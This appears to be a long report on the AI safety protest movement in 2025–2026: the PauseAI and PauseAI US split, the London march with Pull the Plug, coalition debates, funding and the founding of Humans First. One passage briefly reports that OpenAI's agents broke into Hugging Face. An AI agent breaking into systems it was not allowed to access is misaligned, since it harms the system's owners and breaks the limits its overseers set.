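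PauseAI and PauseAI US were legally separate, but PauseAI didn't always present them that way. PauseAI's history of its milestones describes a network "with national organizations like PauseAI US". Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, from late 2025, called PauseAI a network of local organisations and named the American and British ones as the most prominent. By mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes were describing PauseAI US as a distinct entity with different leaders and a different approach.

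Dave Kasten, who works on AI safety and had clashed with Elmore, objected under their post that this history was incomplete. He accepted that the organisations were formally independent but thought donors should know how closely they had worked together at the beginning. Somebody else asked why the organisations had separated. A colleague replied that Fournes knew the history better and would answer when he returned from leave.

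Outsiders understandably confused the two organizations. In March 2026, WXXI News' *The movement to head off an AI catastrophe* (2026) introduced "an organization called PauseAI" and then interviewed Elmore. In April, after someone allegedly tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home, Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported on the questions facing the "anti-AI groups" under a photograph of Elmore. A disclaimer can correct this only for people who read it, and most see only the name.

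The shared name can also spread good publicity. One commenter argued that whatever either organisation did well would reflect well on the other, and that disclaimers would not change this unless one of them changed its name. PauseAI US's development director, Alvaro Cuba, commented under PauseAI's fundraising post, offering to talk to a potential donor. Another reader mocked the two organisations for insisting they were separate while raising money in the same place.

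### The disendorsement

The argument that led to the break was about how campaigners should treat people who work at AI companies. In June 2026 Elmore went through a list of such employees on Doom Debates, a podcast hosted by Liron Shapira, who volunteers for PauseAI US. She also discussed several people in AI safety whom she thought too friendly to the companies. She called the philosopher Joe Carlsmith a "sellout" for joining Anthropic (Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*). Shapira objected when she speculated about people's motives.

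Elmore said that her posts on Twitter represented the worldview PauseAI US wanted to convey, which made the organisation responsible for her manner as well. Kasten cited the remark under PauseAI's fundraising post, accused her of a pattern of personal attacks and said that both organisations had refused his requests to oppose such attacks.

In late summer Fournes emailed PauseAI's supporters to say that it was withdrawing its endorsement of the "current PauseAI US leadership" and that he looked forward to working with supporters in the United States. This wording allowed for American volunteers to stay in the movement, and perhaps for reconciliation with PauseAI US under different leaders.

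PauseAI's stated reason was that it criticises harmful actions but doesn't attack people's character. It called such attacks incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. It also argued that more of the AI safety community would come to support a pause if PauseAI made it easy for them. It said a movement couldn't grow on "an engine fuelled by personal drama and shaming".

Elmore had already defended her approach. She said it was wrong to work for the AI companies, to defend them or to have friends with a stake in what they were doing. She added there was "no 'right' way to deliver this vital critique", because the people hearing it were doing wrong and didn't want to be told. In an essay about infighting, she also used Monty Python's joke about two rival liberation fronts to argue that the fronts "should not just get along".

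### What they disagreed about

PauseAI and PauseAI US hardly disagreed about the demand. PauseAI US also campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI development, and expects most of its good effects to come from making milder safety measures seem reasonable. Both organisations think the danger is extinction. Of the four parts of a message, they differ mainly in the diagnosis, where they disagree about whom to blame.

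PauseAI says a handful of companies are caught in a race that none of them can safely leave on its own. It calls some of them reckless, but its remedy is a treaty that would stop them all at once. Elmore agrees about the treaty but also blames the individuals who choose to do the work. Benford found the same kind of dispute among opponents of nuclear weapons.

Tone is a separate question, since a campaigner could blame individuals politely. Elmore thinks politeness is part of the problem. Cuba defended Elmore's posts, arguing that people who join AI companies otherwise receive almost only praise on Twitter and that some scepticism might make them reconsider. PauseAI thinks hostility drives away people it could persuade. Neither side has produced evidence of how many AI workers have quit or how many potential supporters have stayed away because of the posts.

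The complaints about conduct are more specific. Kasten said that Elmore had repeatedly criticised him for attending a conference that Anthropic employees also attended, and had compared him to a supporter of slavery. A reader of the exchange thought she had reacted to a post in which he seemed friendly with the AI companies. Kasten said the post was a joke. The reader hadn't recognised it as one and didn't blame Elmore for missing it, but Kasten replied that this defence ignored the comparison with slavery.

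Money may have affected the timing. PauseAI was due to run out of money within months, and several people believed that major funders avoided it because of PauseAI US. One claimed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large donor to AI safety, had excluded PauseAI under a broad rule against funding calls for violence, though this account of a private decision is unconfirmed. The same commenter guessed that PauseAI was so anxious about upsetting funders that it now condemned ordinary criticism of people's character.

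Elmore also had difficulties with these donors. In late 2024 the same fund gave PauseAI US nothing in its main round, after several smaller grants. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she wrote that she no longer thought it worth her time to persuade effective altruists. Donors from their movement, which aims to do as much good as possible, have paid for much of AI safety, and an organisation that hopes for their money has more reason to be polite to their friends at AI companies. PauseAI's objection to hostility could still be sincere, even if hostility might also lose it donations.

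The dispute over authority was the hardest to resolve. PauseAI could disown Elmore but couldn't replace her, and the feminists Freeman described had the same problem with their "stars". PauseAI's new power to revoke the name didn't solve this, because PauseAI US was still using the name months later. The charter came too late to settle this dispute, but it may prevent similar ones.

This may not have been a split in Gamson's sense, since the organisations had been formally separate for almost two years. PauseAI's action was closer to the disowning that Gerlach described in movements with many centres.

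### How commentators divided

Many people who discussed the email online agreed with the decision but not with the reason given for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Elmore had criticised in June, wrote that in PauseAI's position he would be "frantic" to sever ties and would probably change its name. He said he wasn't endorsing every argument in the email.

The weakest of those arguments was the link between criticising character and violence. Several commentators pointed out that people judge character from actions, and that the public has good reason to ask whether the head of an AI company keeps his promises. One suggested a compromise: organisations would describe only what a company or person had done, and individuals would draw their own conclusions about character. PauseAI could then say that a company had abandoned a safety commitment without tying every volunteer to a view of the chief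 executive's motives.

Elmore's defenders thought PauseAI was pushing out someone the movement needed. They expected her anger to look mild if AI caused mass unemployment or a serious disaster. Shapira found some of her judgements too subjective but agreed with others, and thought she made it easier for people like him to speak more bluntly. Other people doubted that moral condemnation would change many minds.

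The sharpest exchange was about Elmore's argument for eventually putting people who build dangerous AI on trial, which she compared to the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders. Critics took this as a threat of retroactive punishment and worried about losing the help of safety researchers inside the companies, whose findings PauseAI could show to politicians. Her defenders replied that a fair trial is the established alternative to violence, and that a society would normally prosecute people who recklessly endangered everyone.

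This disagreement will probably last, because it follows from how large both sides believe the danger is. If AI researchers might kill everybody, politely disagreeing with them seems inadequate. But a pause also needs some of those researchers to support it publicly, and they are less likely to do so if they expect the movement to put them on trial.

Commentators also argued about who should give up the name. One proposed that funders pay for a settlement in which Elmore would hand "PauseAI US" to the international organisation and start a more confrontational group under a new name. PauseAI could instead end the confusion without anybody's permission by changing its own name, but it would lose a name it had spent three years making known, and one commentator worried that the change would reward the behaviour PauseAI objected to.

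### What followed

The break left American volunteers with an awkward choice, because PauseAI said it wanted to keep working with them but had disowned the leaders of the obvious organisation for them to join. One popular blogger sided with PauseAI but told American readers they could join PauseAI US despite its faults, ask PauseAI about its plans to expand into the United States, or join a smaller group called StopTheRace.

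The gap is serious because American and Chinese companies develop most frontier AI. Even before the break, one person who admired PauseAI's strategy had decided not to donate because the group worked in neither country. That person guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if American policymakers pushed for it instead of Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for the number. Australian volunteers replied that other governments could press the United States and China to negotiate.

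Some people had stayed away from PauseAI because of the association. One, who welcomed the separation, said Elmore's hostility had made them uncomfortable about joining PauseAI UK because they thought PauseAI endorsed it. The same reputation attracted others. A potential donor who read Elmore's posts before the break liked much of what she wrote, and thought PauseAI US was a good place to donate because Anthropic employees were unlikely to fund it. These individual anecdotes can't show whether PauseAI gained more supporters than the movement lost.

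PauseAI US kept lobbying after the break. About four days after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, it brought volunteers to Washington to meet their representatives. In Shapira's interview that autumn, *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, Elmore says congressional offices had become far more receptive and wanted detailed advice on legislation. Shapira recalls that staff who had refused to consider a treaty asked a couple of weeks later how much money the government's AI safety institute should get. Both credit the resignation for the change. Losing PauseAI's endorsement doesn't seem to have mattered much, at least in these offices, perhaps because legislators care more about hearing from their own voters.

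Elmore began the same interview by correcting Shapira's introduction, saying that her organisation's full name was PauseAI US and that other countries had their own PauseAIs. A few minutes later she quoted congressional offices asking what "PauseAI" could do for them. She also criticised Yudkowsky for public behaviour that she thought alienated people and damaged the cause, a complaint similar to PauseAI's about her.

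The break hadn't solved the shortage of money either. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, a roundup published on 25 November 2026, Gates (2026) argued that grassroots groups were still badly underfunded and needed more money within weeks. Gates also warned that groups short of money can grow too cautious to act when they could achieve something.

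## The London march of February 2026: safety and ethics groups behind one demand

In February 2026, PauseAI's British chapter, PauseAI UK, marched through London with Pull the Plug, a group it agreed with far less than it did with PauseAI US. Pull the Plug campaigned on the harm AI products were already doing, while PauseAI UK focused on what future systems might do. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who had earlier helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, founded Pull the Plug. Months after the march, PauseAI disowned PauseAI US, although both wanted the same treaty.

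Both the safety groups and the ethics groups wanted AI companies to slow down. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, made this shared demand the focus of his speech outside Google DeepMind, Transformer reported. He told the marchers that their concerns ranged from safety to art and that they didn't agree on everything, but that they had all reached the same conclusion. That conclusion didn't specify who should slow down or how.

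### Two sign-up pages for one march

Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, announced the plan online on 4 February. In *Joseph Miller's Quick takes*, Miller (2026) wrote that most people in AI safety liked broad protests in theory but, in his experience, had misgivings about working with groups that don't emphasise extinction. He had found Pull the Plug's organisers sincere and good to work with. He had also kept the two groups' brands apart, with separate sign-up pages and separate demands.

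On its page, PauseAI asked the head of every AI company to support a "pause in principle", a promise to pause if all the others did so at the same time and independent auditors checked that they had. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already told a reporter that he would support one, so PauseAI counted his company as done and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the other two of the top three. On its sign-up form, Pull the Plug asked the British government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions, but did not mention a pause or extinction.

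| | PauseAI UK | Pull the Plug |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | Companies are racing towards systems that could cause human extinction | AI products already harm people, who had no say in them |
| Who should act first | The heads of AI companies | The British government |
| Demand | Public support for a pause that everyone would observe | Citizens' assemblies with binding decisions |
| Tactics in February 2026 | A legal march | A legal march |
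| Tactics by autumn 2026 | Legal protest and lobbying | Disrupting industry events as well |

The organisers did not settle on one name for the march. Pull the Plug called it "March Against the Machines", and PauseAI used the same title on a version of its page that showed 24 people registered. Another version, with 92 registered, had the title "AI Safety March". Registrations normally go up, so this version is probably the later one, and PauseAI probably changed the title to suit its own message.

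The two groups therefore had to agree only on a date, a route, a list of speakers and a promise to keep the march legal and nonviolent. This made the alliance quick to arrange, but each group was also free to invite people whose message the other would dislike.

### What the marchers heard

PauseAI's leaders talked about existential risk and weapons. Irina Tavera, its organising director, warned about autonomous weapons and compared AI to the early nuclear age, when governments also had to choose between cooperating and competing. Fournes said he had left the AI industry after twelve years. Real Media's *Pull the Plug* reports that he wanted the public to see working in AI as antisocial. His position was close to Holly Elmore's view of AI workers, but he condemned the work rather than anyone's character. PauseAI relied on that distinction when it broke with her that summer.

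Other speakers had different subjects. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a £1.5 billion case against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about the power of technology companies and hardly mentioned AI. Tom Stoneham, a philosopher at the University of York, talked about electricity. About 140 planned British data centres had requested a total of 50 gigawatts, more than the country's peak use in February. Mad Youth Organise, another group involved, wanted a tax on big technology companies to fund mental health programmes.

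The chants were just as varied. Marchers shouted "Pause AI! 'Cause we don't wanna die!", but also "Stop the slop!" (meaning low-quality AI content) and "Techbros, back in the basement!" The last chant started a long argument in PauseAI UK's group chat about whether "techbro" was a useful word. One member thought the word's opponents had won.

*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is an account by a first-time protester who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. About half the placards had PauseAI's messages and a third had Pull the Plug's. But most of the speeches struck the attendee as generic left-wing hostility to big technology companies, with a few references to extinction. A complaint that nuclear reactors would power data centres especially annoyed the attendee, who saw nothing wrong with nuclear power. The attendee might go to another PauseAI protest, but probably not one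 organised with a group they disliked.

The attendee also guessed that Pull the Plug and the smaller groups had picked most of the speakers. If so, PauseAI gave up much of its control over the message, because speakers set the tone of a march more than placards do.

### How many came

The organisers estimated that about 300 people marched, and only the Extinction Rebellion volunteer's estimate of "thousands" was higher. The attendee guessed 300 and thought there was an 80% chance that the true number was between 200 and 500. Real Media reported a couple of hundred. The Spectator's Lloyd Evans, who came to mock the march, counted 100 people at the opening rally.

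Even the lowest of these counts is large for a PauseAI protest. Miller and a fellow campaigner held PauseAI's first British protest outside DeepMind in 2023 with a table, a banner, academic papers and chocolate brownies, according to Westminster Extra's *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*. In the summer of 2025, a protest still drew fewer than 50 people.

Some of the increase would probably have happened without an alliance. Miller estimates that PauseAI UK's protests double in size about every seven months. Starting from 50 people, eight months of growth at that rate gives

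50 × 2^(8/7) ≈ 110.

PauseAI UK says the two groups turned out in equal numbers, which would put its share at about 150. Another marcher, going by online registrations, guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one, which would put PauseAI's share at about 75. PauseAI's expected turnout of 110 falls between these estimates. So the alliance seems to have added Pull the Plug's supporters to roughly the same crowd PauseAI would have drawn anyway. These figures are very rough, though, and Miller's growth rate probably includes the march itself.

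In March 2026, protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office with a demand close to PauseAI's in London, that companies should commit to pausing if everyone else did. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. The London march drew more people, although San Francisco has far more AI workers. This fits the idea that a broader coalition attracts more people, but two protests in different countries can't establish it.

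### From a march to a list

After the march, people went to a church hall in Bloomsbury for hot food and a people's assembly, which the campaign group Assemble organised. They sat in small groups at about a dozen tables and discussed what worried them about AI and what to do about it. Each group then reported to the room, and someone summarised the reports.

At the attendee's table, three of the six people were mainly worried about extinction. Extinction came first in both the table's report and the final summary, but each time as one item among many. Another table reported that the thing they could all agree on was that people should be able to hide the AI button in apps such as WhatsApp.

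Extinction can become a small part of a shared list of concerns without anyone suppressing the subject. If half the people at a table fear one thing and the other half fear five others, a list that gives each fear one item will have six items, and the fear that half the people share will be only one of them. Similarly, a group that looks for a remedy nobody objects to will tend to settle on a modest one.

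Several people who discussed the event online also disliked the idea of assemblies deciding AI policy. One thought binding assemblies would be a disaster because large parts of the public had been wrong about vaccines and nuclear power. Another replied that a real citizens' assembly pays a small group to study a question in depth and hear from experts. The gathering in Bloomsbury was not a fair test of such an assembly, which is supposed to represent the population, because everyone in the hall had chosen to come to a protest about AI.

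### How reporters described it

The day before the march, CNA's *UK activists plan protests over climate, social impacts of AI data centres* listed it among the biggest events in a weekend of protests against data centres. Global Action Plan, an environmental charity, was coordinating the protests, and Computer Weekly's *UK to see weekend protests against ‘dirty datacentres’* names Pull the Plug as one of the participating groups. Pull the Plug had therefore made the march part of a second coalition, which had a third demand.

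Real Media presented the marchers as people who wanted regulation but weren't against AI itself. A volunteer for Extinction Rebellion UK thought the march's message was close to that group's three demands: tell the truth, act now and decide together. When a passing lawyer asked about their biggest fears, the volunteer first thought of AI in warfare and surveillance. That seemed hard to explain to a stranger in the street, so the volunteer started with the energy and water that data centres use.

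*My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (Evans, 2026) is hostile, but it reported the danger of extinction more clearly than some of the friendly coverage did. It describes a student starting the chant "If they build Big AI, every one of us will die" and the crowd taking it up enthusiastically. The attendee who most wanted to hear about extinction didn't mention this chant. One person at the march can easily miss what another finds most striking, which is a reason not to rely too much on either account.

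### Pull the Plug's turn to direct action

In February the two groups disagreed about the danger and agreed on tactics. By the autumn this had partly reversed.

Pull the Plug had about 300 members by October 2026, most of them between 20 and 40. Some had come from Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. One member climbed onto a chair at an AI conference in London and denounced the people in charge of the technology, and a video of it got 153,000 likes on Instagram. Others walked into a hotel dinner where an executive of the chip maker Nvidia was speaking, unfurled a banner and shouted until staff wrestled them out.

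A 28-year-old bartender who filmed the dinner protest had joined the group because she was worried about catastrophic risk. She had become alarmed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. The group had begun with a focus on existing harms but was now recruiting people who shared PauseAI's fears.

PauseAI grew in response to the same news. About 100 people a week offered to volunteer after the Hugging Face attack, twice as many as before, and 681 did so in the week of Coxon's resignation. But it still forbids its members to break the law. Fournes calls direct action like that of climate protesters who glued themselves to roads "extremely counterproductive". He expects the public to recoil and AI companies to portray the whole movement as criminal. Shouting at a dinner is much milder than blocking a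 road, but PauseAI has no say in what Pull the Plug does next, because the two groups never had common rules that either could enforce.

PauseAI UK called its November march the March Against AI Extinction, a name that would have suited few of February's outside speakers. Opponents of data centres had meanwhile formed a much bigger alliance of their own. TechRadar's *Europe-wide protests call to 'stop dirty data centers' following mounting opposition* (2026) reports that more than 100 organisations in 15 European countries were demanding a moratorium on large new data centres.

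PauseAI's demand is the easier of the two February demands to check because PauseAI named the people who had to make a statement. Dario Amodei's call in September to "pace the frontier" moved Anthropic closer to meeting it. There is little reason to credit the marchers, however, because his call came almost seven months after the march and followed a summer of serious incidents.

### The fear of capture

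Anton Leicht predicted trouble of this kind in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, before Pull the Plug existed. He thinks arguments about losing control of AI are too complicated to attract large crowds, so organisers will have to draw on anger about jobs, the environment and technology companies. Those grievances are simpler and more popular than the original one, so they can take over once the people who hold them join. He expects the movement to end up with an "everything bagel of populist commitments".

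Strict message control could prevent this in some movements, but Leicht doubts that it can in AI safety, for two reasons. First, the right policies keep changing. A movement formed around stopping at the level of GPT-4, or around a legal limit on the computation used to train a model, would now be campaigning for something unworkable. Experts can drop a demand when the facts change, but people who have marched for it tend to feel betrayed if it is dropped. Second, nobody can see the risk of extinction go down. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone accepted road deaths as the measure of success, but AI safety has no such measure.

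Leicht also worries about losing support that already exists. Politicians pay attention to a few thousand campaigners because they take them as a sign of what millions of voters think. If AI safety donors turn out to have organised the campaigners, politicians can dismiss them as astroturf, a paid campaign posing as a spontaneous one, and may then dismiss genuine public concern too. He prefers groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as students or artists.

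The march supports some of this. The speeches and the assembly drifted towards louder grievances, and Pull the Plug's main backer is an anonymous person who works in the AI industry, a fact an opponent would use. But PauseAI itself was not captured. It kept its name, its demand and its own sign-up page, and by November its marches were more explicitly about extinction than before. People who cared mainly about data centres had their own campaign to join.

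Leicht's point about outdated demands applies less to a pause, because PauseAI's version isn't tied to a particular model or amount of computation and so will date more slowly. He also compares AI safety with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which held together people with very different motives because it had one big goal, and he says AI safety has no goal as ambitious. A global treaty to stop frontier development seems ambitious enough. Leicht could still answer that a pause is unworkable, but that would be an objection to the policy rather than to the breadth of the movement behind it.

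### Allies who mean different things

When Miller announced the march, one objection was that conflationary alliances can backfire. The term comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch and describes alliances that form because people use the same word to mean different things. In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*, Critch (2023) describes interviews about what people meant by "consciousness". They meant many different things, usually some experience they noticed in themselves and valued. Because they used the same word, they could all agree that consciousness matters morally without realising how little they agreed on what it was.

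The danger is that the allies win, somebody has to decide what the word means in practice, and most of them discover only then that they were campaigning for something else.

The London march is a weak example of allies overlooking their differences, because Fournes told everyone from the start that they disagreed, and allies who know their differences can plan for them. "Slow down" is still ambiguous enough to cause trouble. PauseAI wants companies to stop training more powerful models. An illustrator who objects to AI copying her work wants companies to stop using it, which a pause on new models would not achieve. Someone worried about water use wants fewer data centres. A government could satisfy any one of them without giving the other two anything they want.

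In *Keep the Coalition Large*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares welcome as allies anyone who wants to stop superintelligence, whatever they think about AI art or military drones. But they ask these allies not to add those issues to the demand, since every extra demand excludes the people who disagree with it. They compare this with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each considered the other a terrible threat but still cooperated to avoid nuclear war. By this standard, the London organisers were right to welcome the illustrators but should not have let so many of the speeches be about other subjects.

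### The case for a wider movement

Supporters of a broad movement argue that the narrow approach has gone badly. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that AI safety advocates backed, applied only to the largest and most expensive models and mainly required safety plans, audits and protection for whistleblowers. The leading AI companies strongly opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Supporters conclude that if companies fight even modest rules this hard, advocates gain little by being modest and need voters behind them.

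Many voters are already unhappy about AI. In an NBC News poll cited by Transformer, AI had a worse net rating than ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. Transformer argues that worries about jobs and surveillance can lead people to worry about losing control of AI altogether, but that safety advocates will have to give up some control of their story to benefit. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing outreach for Humans First, said people talk about what they feel now, but this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

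Some researchers had reached a similar position by thinking about policy. *We are fighting a shared battle* argues that the steps needed to reduce harm are broadly the same whether or not the harm is existential, so people who disagree deeply about AI should still work together. This is true of some policies, such as making developers liable for damage, but less true of assemblies, chatbot rules or a tax for mental health.

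Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab doubted that AI campaigners could agree on a common goal as climate groups had, but suggested to Transformer that they could meet regularly to look for one. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, is more pessimistic. He thinks passionate people who misunderstand the problem would overwhelm the alliance, and says the two sides can't agree on the facts about data centre water use, for example. Marchers in London often brought up water, and the attendee who feared extinction considered it one of the "dumb" concerns.

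The disagreement depends partly on whether a campaign lacks votes or understanding. One person who replied to Miller would have favoured a coalition if good policies already existed and needed only more votes. But they thought the policies needed to prevent catastrophe were so drastic that politicians would adopt them only after understanding what superintelligence is, and most listeners imagine a better chatbot. In their view, talking about other harms uses up time without helping anybody understand. PauseAI UK is more hopeful. It treats more familiar fears as a step towards fear of extinction, as PauseAI's campaign about jobs does, but its evidence is still mostly anecdotal.

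### Whether one fear drives out another

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people to test the ethics camp's complaint that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits, then asked how worried they were about each kind of risk.

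*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. People were more concerned about bias, misinformation and job losses than about extinction, whichever headlines they read.

Hoes summarised the second finding by saying that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that someone who uses that phrase is unlikely to have slanted the study in favour of existential risk campaigners. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes claimed only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones.

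That caution is sensible, because the experiments measured what individuals said just after reading a few headlines. People can easily worry about two things at once, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time for debate. Discussion of extinction could take up a committee's only AI hearing of the year even if it made no voter less worried about other AI harms.

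The safety campaigners in London also complained of the reverse, that present harms were crowding out extinction. They objected that a march that could have been about superintelligence spent much of its time on other things, not that a speech about Apple would make anyone less frightened of superintelligence. The experiments don't address this loss of time, which the assembly's long list suggests is a real problem.

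If worrying about one AI risk doesn't make people worry less about others, a campaign can lead with whichever reason works best. Social Change Lab tested which one that might be and, Transformer reported, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. This should interest both sides, since weapons are a present concern for ethics campaigners and part of PauseAI's case about the future. Tavera had already chosen weapons as the subject of her speech. That week the Pentagon was in a public fight with Anthropic over military use of the company's models, but the marchers Transformer's reporter asked about it hadn't been following the story.

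People can also see AI as a threat without supporting a pause. Someone alarmed by armed drones, for example, might want to ban only those. To choose between reasons, campaigners would need to know which one makes people back the demand, and whether they still back it after hearing an opponent's argument. Miller's experience handing out leaflets in Brixton in the autumn suggests the answer may vary with age. People there mostly mentioned children learning less at school and sloppy work in offices, and the younger ones more often brought up AI killing everyone.

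## Separate messages for separate audiences: shared funders, Humans First and Irreplaceable

If people of different ages and politics worry about different things, a movement could give each audience its own organisation and message. American AI safety groups came to this idea late. Their policy organisations had used similar messages for years, although nobody had ordered them to.

### How a few donors produced one outlook

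Leicht's *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* attributes this similarity to how the field grew. In 2021 hardly anyone outside effective altruism and the overlapping rationalist community expected AI to become powerful and dangerous soon. Those who did built policy organisations with money from very few sources. The main funder was the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX also gave money for a time. The organisations recruited from a few universities and through career advisers such as 80,000 Hours. The same donors decided which organisations to start, the same closely connected leaders decided which ideas to pursue, and founders copied whatever had worked elsewhere.

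If a donor in that position picks applicants who share an outlook, and those applicants have all trained in the same places, their organisations will tend to say similar things without the donor having to edit their press releases.

This worked well at first, and Leicht calls the early period "astoundingly successful". It caused problems once AI became a partisan subject. Leicht thinks that when part of the movement adopts a policy or framing, most of the rest follows without public disagreement, so everyone is blamed if it goes badly. His example is California's SB 1047. Some groups took a risk in trying to get the bill past a party establishment friendly to technology companies, and when they failed, most safety organisations suffered for it.

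The network was easy for opponents to attack. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, called all of it a "doomer industrial complex", a phrase that Eva Roytburg (2025) examined for Fortune. When effective altruism was compared to a cult, one defender joked to her that he would like to see a cult that saved 50,000 lives a year. His reply defends effective altruism as a whole but doesn't separate any AI group from it.

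Leicht doesn't measure how similar the groups are. He acknowledges that they may disagree more in private, but argues that this hardly helps if politicians can't see it. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* calls AI safety "less a united movement than a coalition of camps", but that description also covers engineers and critics of present harms, while Leicht is writing about policy organisations.

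### Leicht's remedy

Leicht starts with two strategies that both look promising. Safety advocates could keep a spotless reputation with national security officials, so that the officials consult them after somebody misuses AI on a large scale. Or they could ally with workers who are losing their jobs to AI and help pass a broad bill that includes measures for both groups. One organisation can't easily do both, because officials who want advice on preventing an attack may distrust people who have just campaigned against automation.

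He proposes that different organisations do each, and that they differ in substance. One might make a Christian conservative case about conserving creation, and another a left-wing case against the power of technology companies. Others could work only on AI agents or only on security. He would also separate four jobs that most safety groups now combine: passing on what experts agree about, researching policy, lobbying for it and stirring up the public. A famous scientist looks less neutral when the organisation promoting the scientist's views also lobbies for a bill.

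An openly Republican group could help plan the party's platform and get its staff appointed to government jobs, which a bipartisan group rarely manages. It could also take a risk without involving everyone else. Leicht thinks, in hindsight, that somebody might well have started an AI safety group for Trump supporters in 2023.

He insists that the differences be real. He thinks groups should sometimes oppose each other's bills in public, so that when one gets into trouble the others can point to a record of disagreement. He also hopes that separate groups would raise money from different donors, since donors who care about labour or national security far outnumber those who care about AI safety in general.

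One reader objected that pretence would be easier than Leicht supposes. A small organisation could present itself as very conservative while its staff kept in touch with colleagues on the other side, which would let the movement stay in agreement and avoid damaging infighting. The reader also thought the problem was mainly American, because few other countries are so bitterly divided.

A more serious difficulty is that a group with its own donors and convictions can drop the demand it was supposed to carry. Leicht would presumably accept that as a consequence of independence, but it means that if unbundling succeeds, nobody can keep the separate groups coordinated. ControlAI chose instead to make the same argument to every party, because politicians compare what they are told.

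Funding sources have broadened somewhat since Leicht wrote. Humanity AI, a group of foundations, has committed $500 million, according to the MacArthur Foundation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that political committees aligned with AI safety have become a major source of campaign money. Humanity AI's interests range from driverless cars to automated lending decisions, so a group that talks only about extinction may still depend on the old donors.

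### Alike, but without a common bill

Jason Green-Lowe had a different complaint about the same network. He directed the Center for AI Policy, which sought to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. In the first of six planned posts on AI governance, he wrote that the field's traditional donors had not funded the centre's continued work and that it would close without new money within 30 days. He thought the centre had been doing well. The donors may have disagreed, and outsiders can't easily judge who was right. But the field has so few donors that a group they turn down has almost no other source of funding.

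His series also dealt with "orphaned" policies, promising proposals that no organisation was pushing. In the discussion that followed, someone from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, complained that the movement was badly uncoordinated, with everyone promoting their own idea. Far more people agreed about the risks than about the solutions. As a shared policy, CeSIA proposed a set of red lines that AI developers must not cross. It argued that rival states had agreed on nuclear non-proliferation during the Cold War, that many institutes and advocacy groups already liked red lines, and that most AI companies had accepted the principle at a summit in Seoul. But the red lines were still too vague for anyone to apply.

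A person who had tried to coordinate American advocates said the effort had helped somewhat. Groups learned what the others were working on, but they did not then pick one task and move their staff to it. The organiser didn't expect them to, because they had different funders, principles and interests. This is one participant's assessment, and the participant doesn't name any bill that the effort advanced or failed to advance. The Pro-Human AI Coalition did not take up the same work until September 2026.

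Leicht's complaint and CeSIA's can both be true, because the groups shared a diagnosis and a vocabulary but not a specific demand. Funding incentives may make this worse, since a group asking a donor for money needs its own project, and supporting another group's bill is hard to present as one. The organiser's reply is somewhat at odds with Leicht's history, because the organiser lists different funders as an obstacle while Leicht blames a few shared funders. Possibly the large donors made the groups similar, while smaller donors still pulled them towards different projects.

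This is close to the worst combination for the groups, which were similar enough for opponents to blame them all for a single failure but too divided to bring a legislator a shared bill.

### Humans First, for left and right

Humans First began as an attempt to reach people these policy groups had never reached. Joe Allen, who covered AI for Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast, wanted a movement that could include both Trump supporters and disaffected liberals. He objected to AI mainly as a form of transhumanism, the belief that technology can take people beyond the human condition. He told Transformer that he had never been convinced AI would bring collective ruin, but that he found the warnings compelling enough to build a movement on.

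In 2025 Allen met Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety, and they began to discuss the idea that summer. Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the organisation in California in January 2026. The centre lent money and also looked for someone to deliver the message. Its staff asked other advocates who could lead the organisation's conservative half, and Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, suggested Amy Kremer.

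Humans First launched in March as a nonpartisan group, and some of its early figures had signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Kremer led outreach to conservatives, and Alexander McCoy, who had organised events for Kamala Harris, led outreach to progressives. Their outreach took place in very different settings. According to Spitfire News, the group held town halls in four Florida cities in its first week of touring, and Allen promoted the tour on *War Room*. Later that month, about 75 people met in a Manhattan church building, where Jeremy Ornstein, a former organiser with the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement, warned them about billionaires and tyrants.

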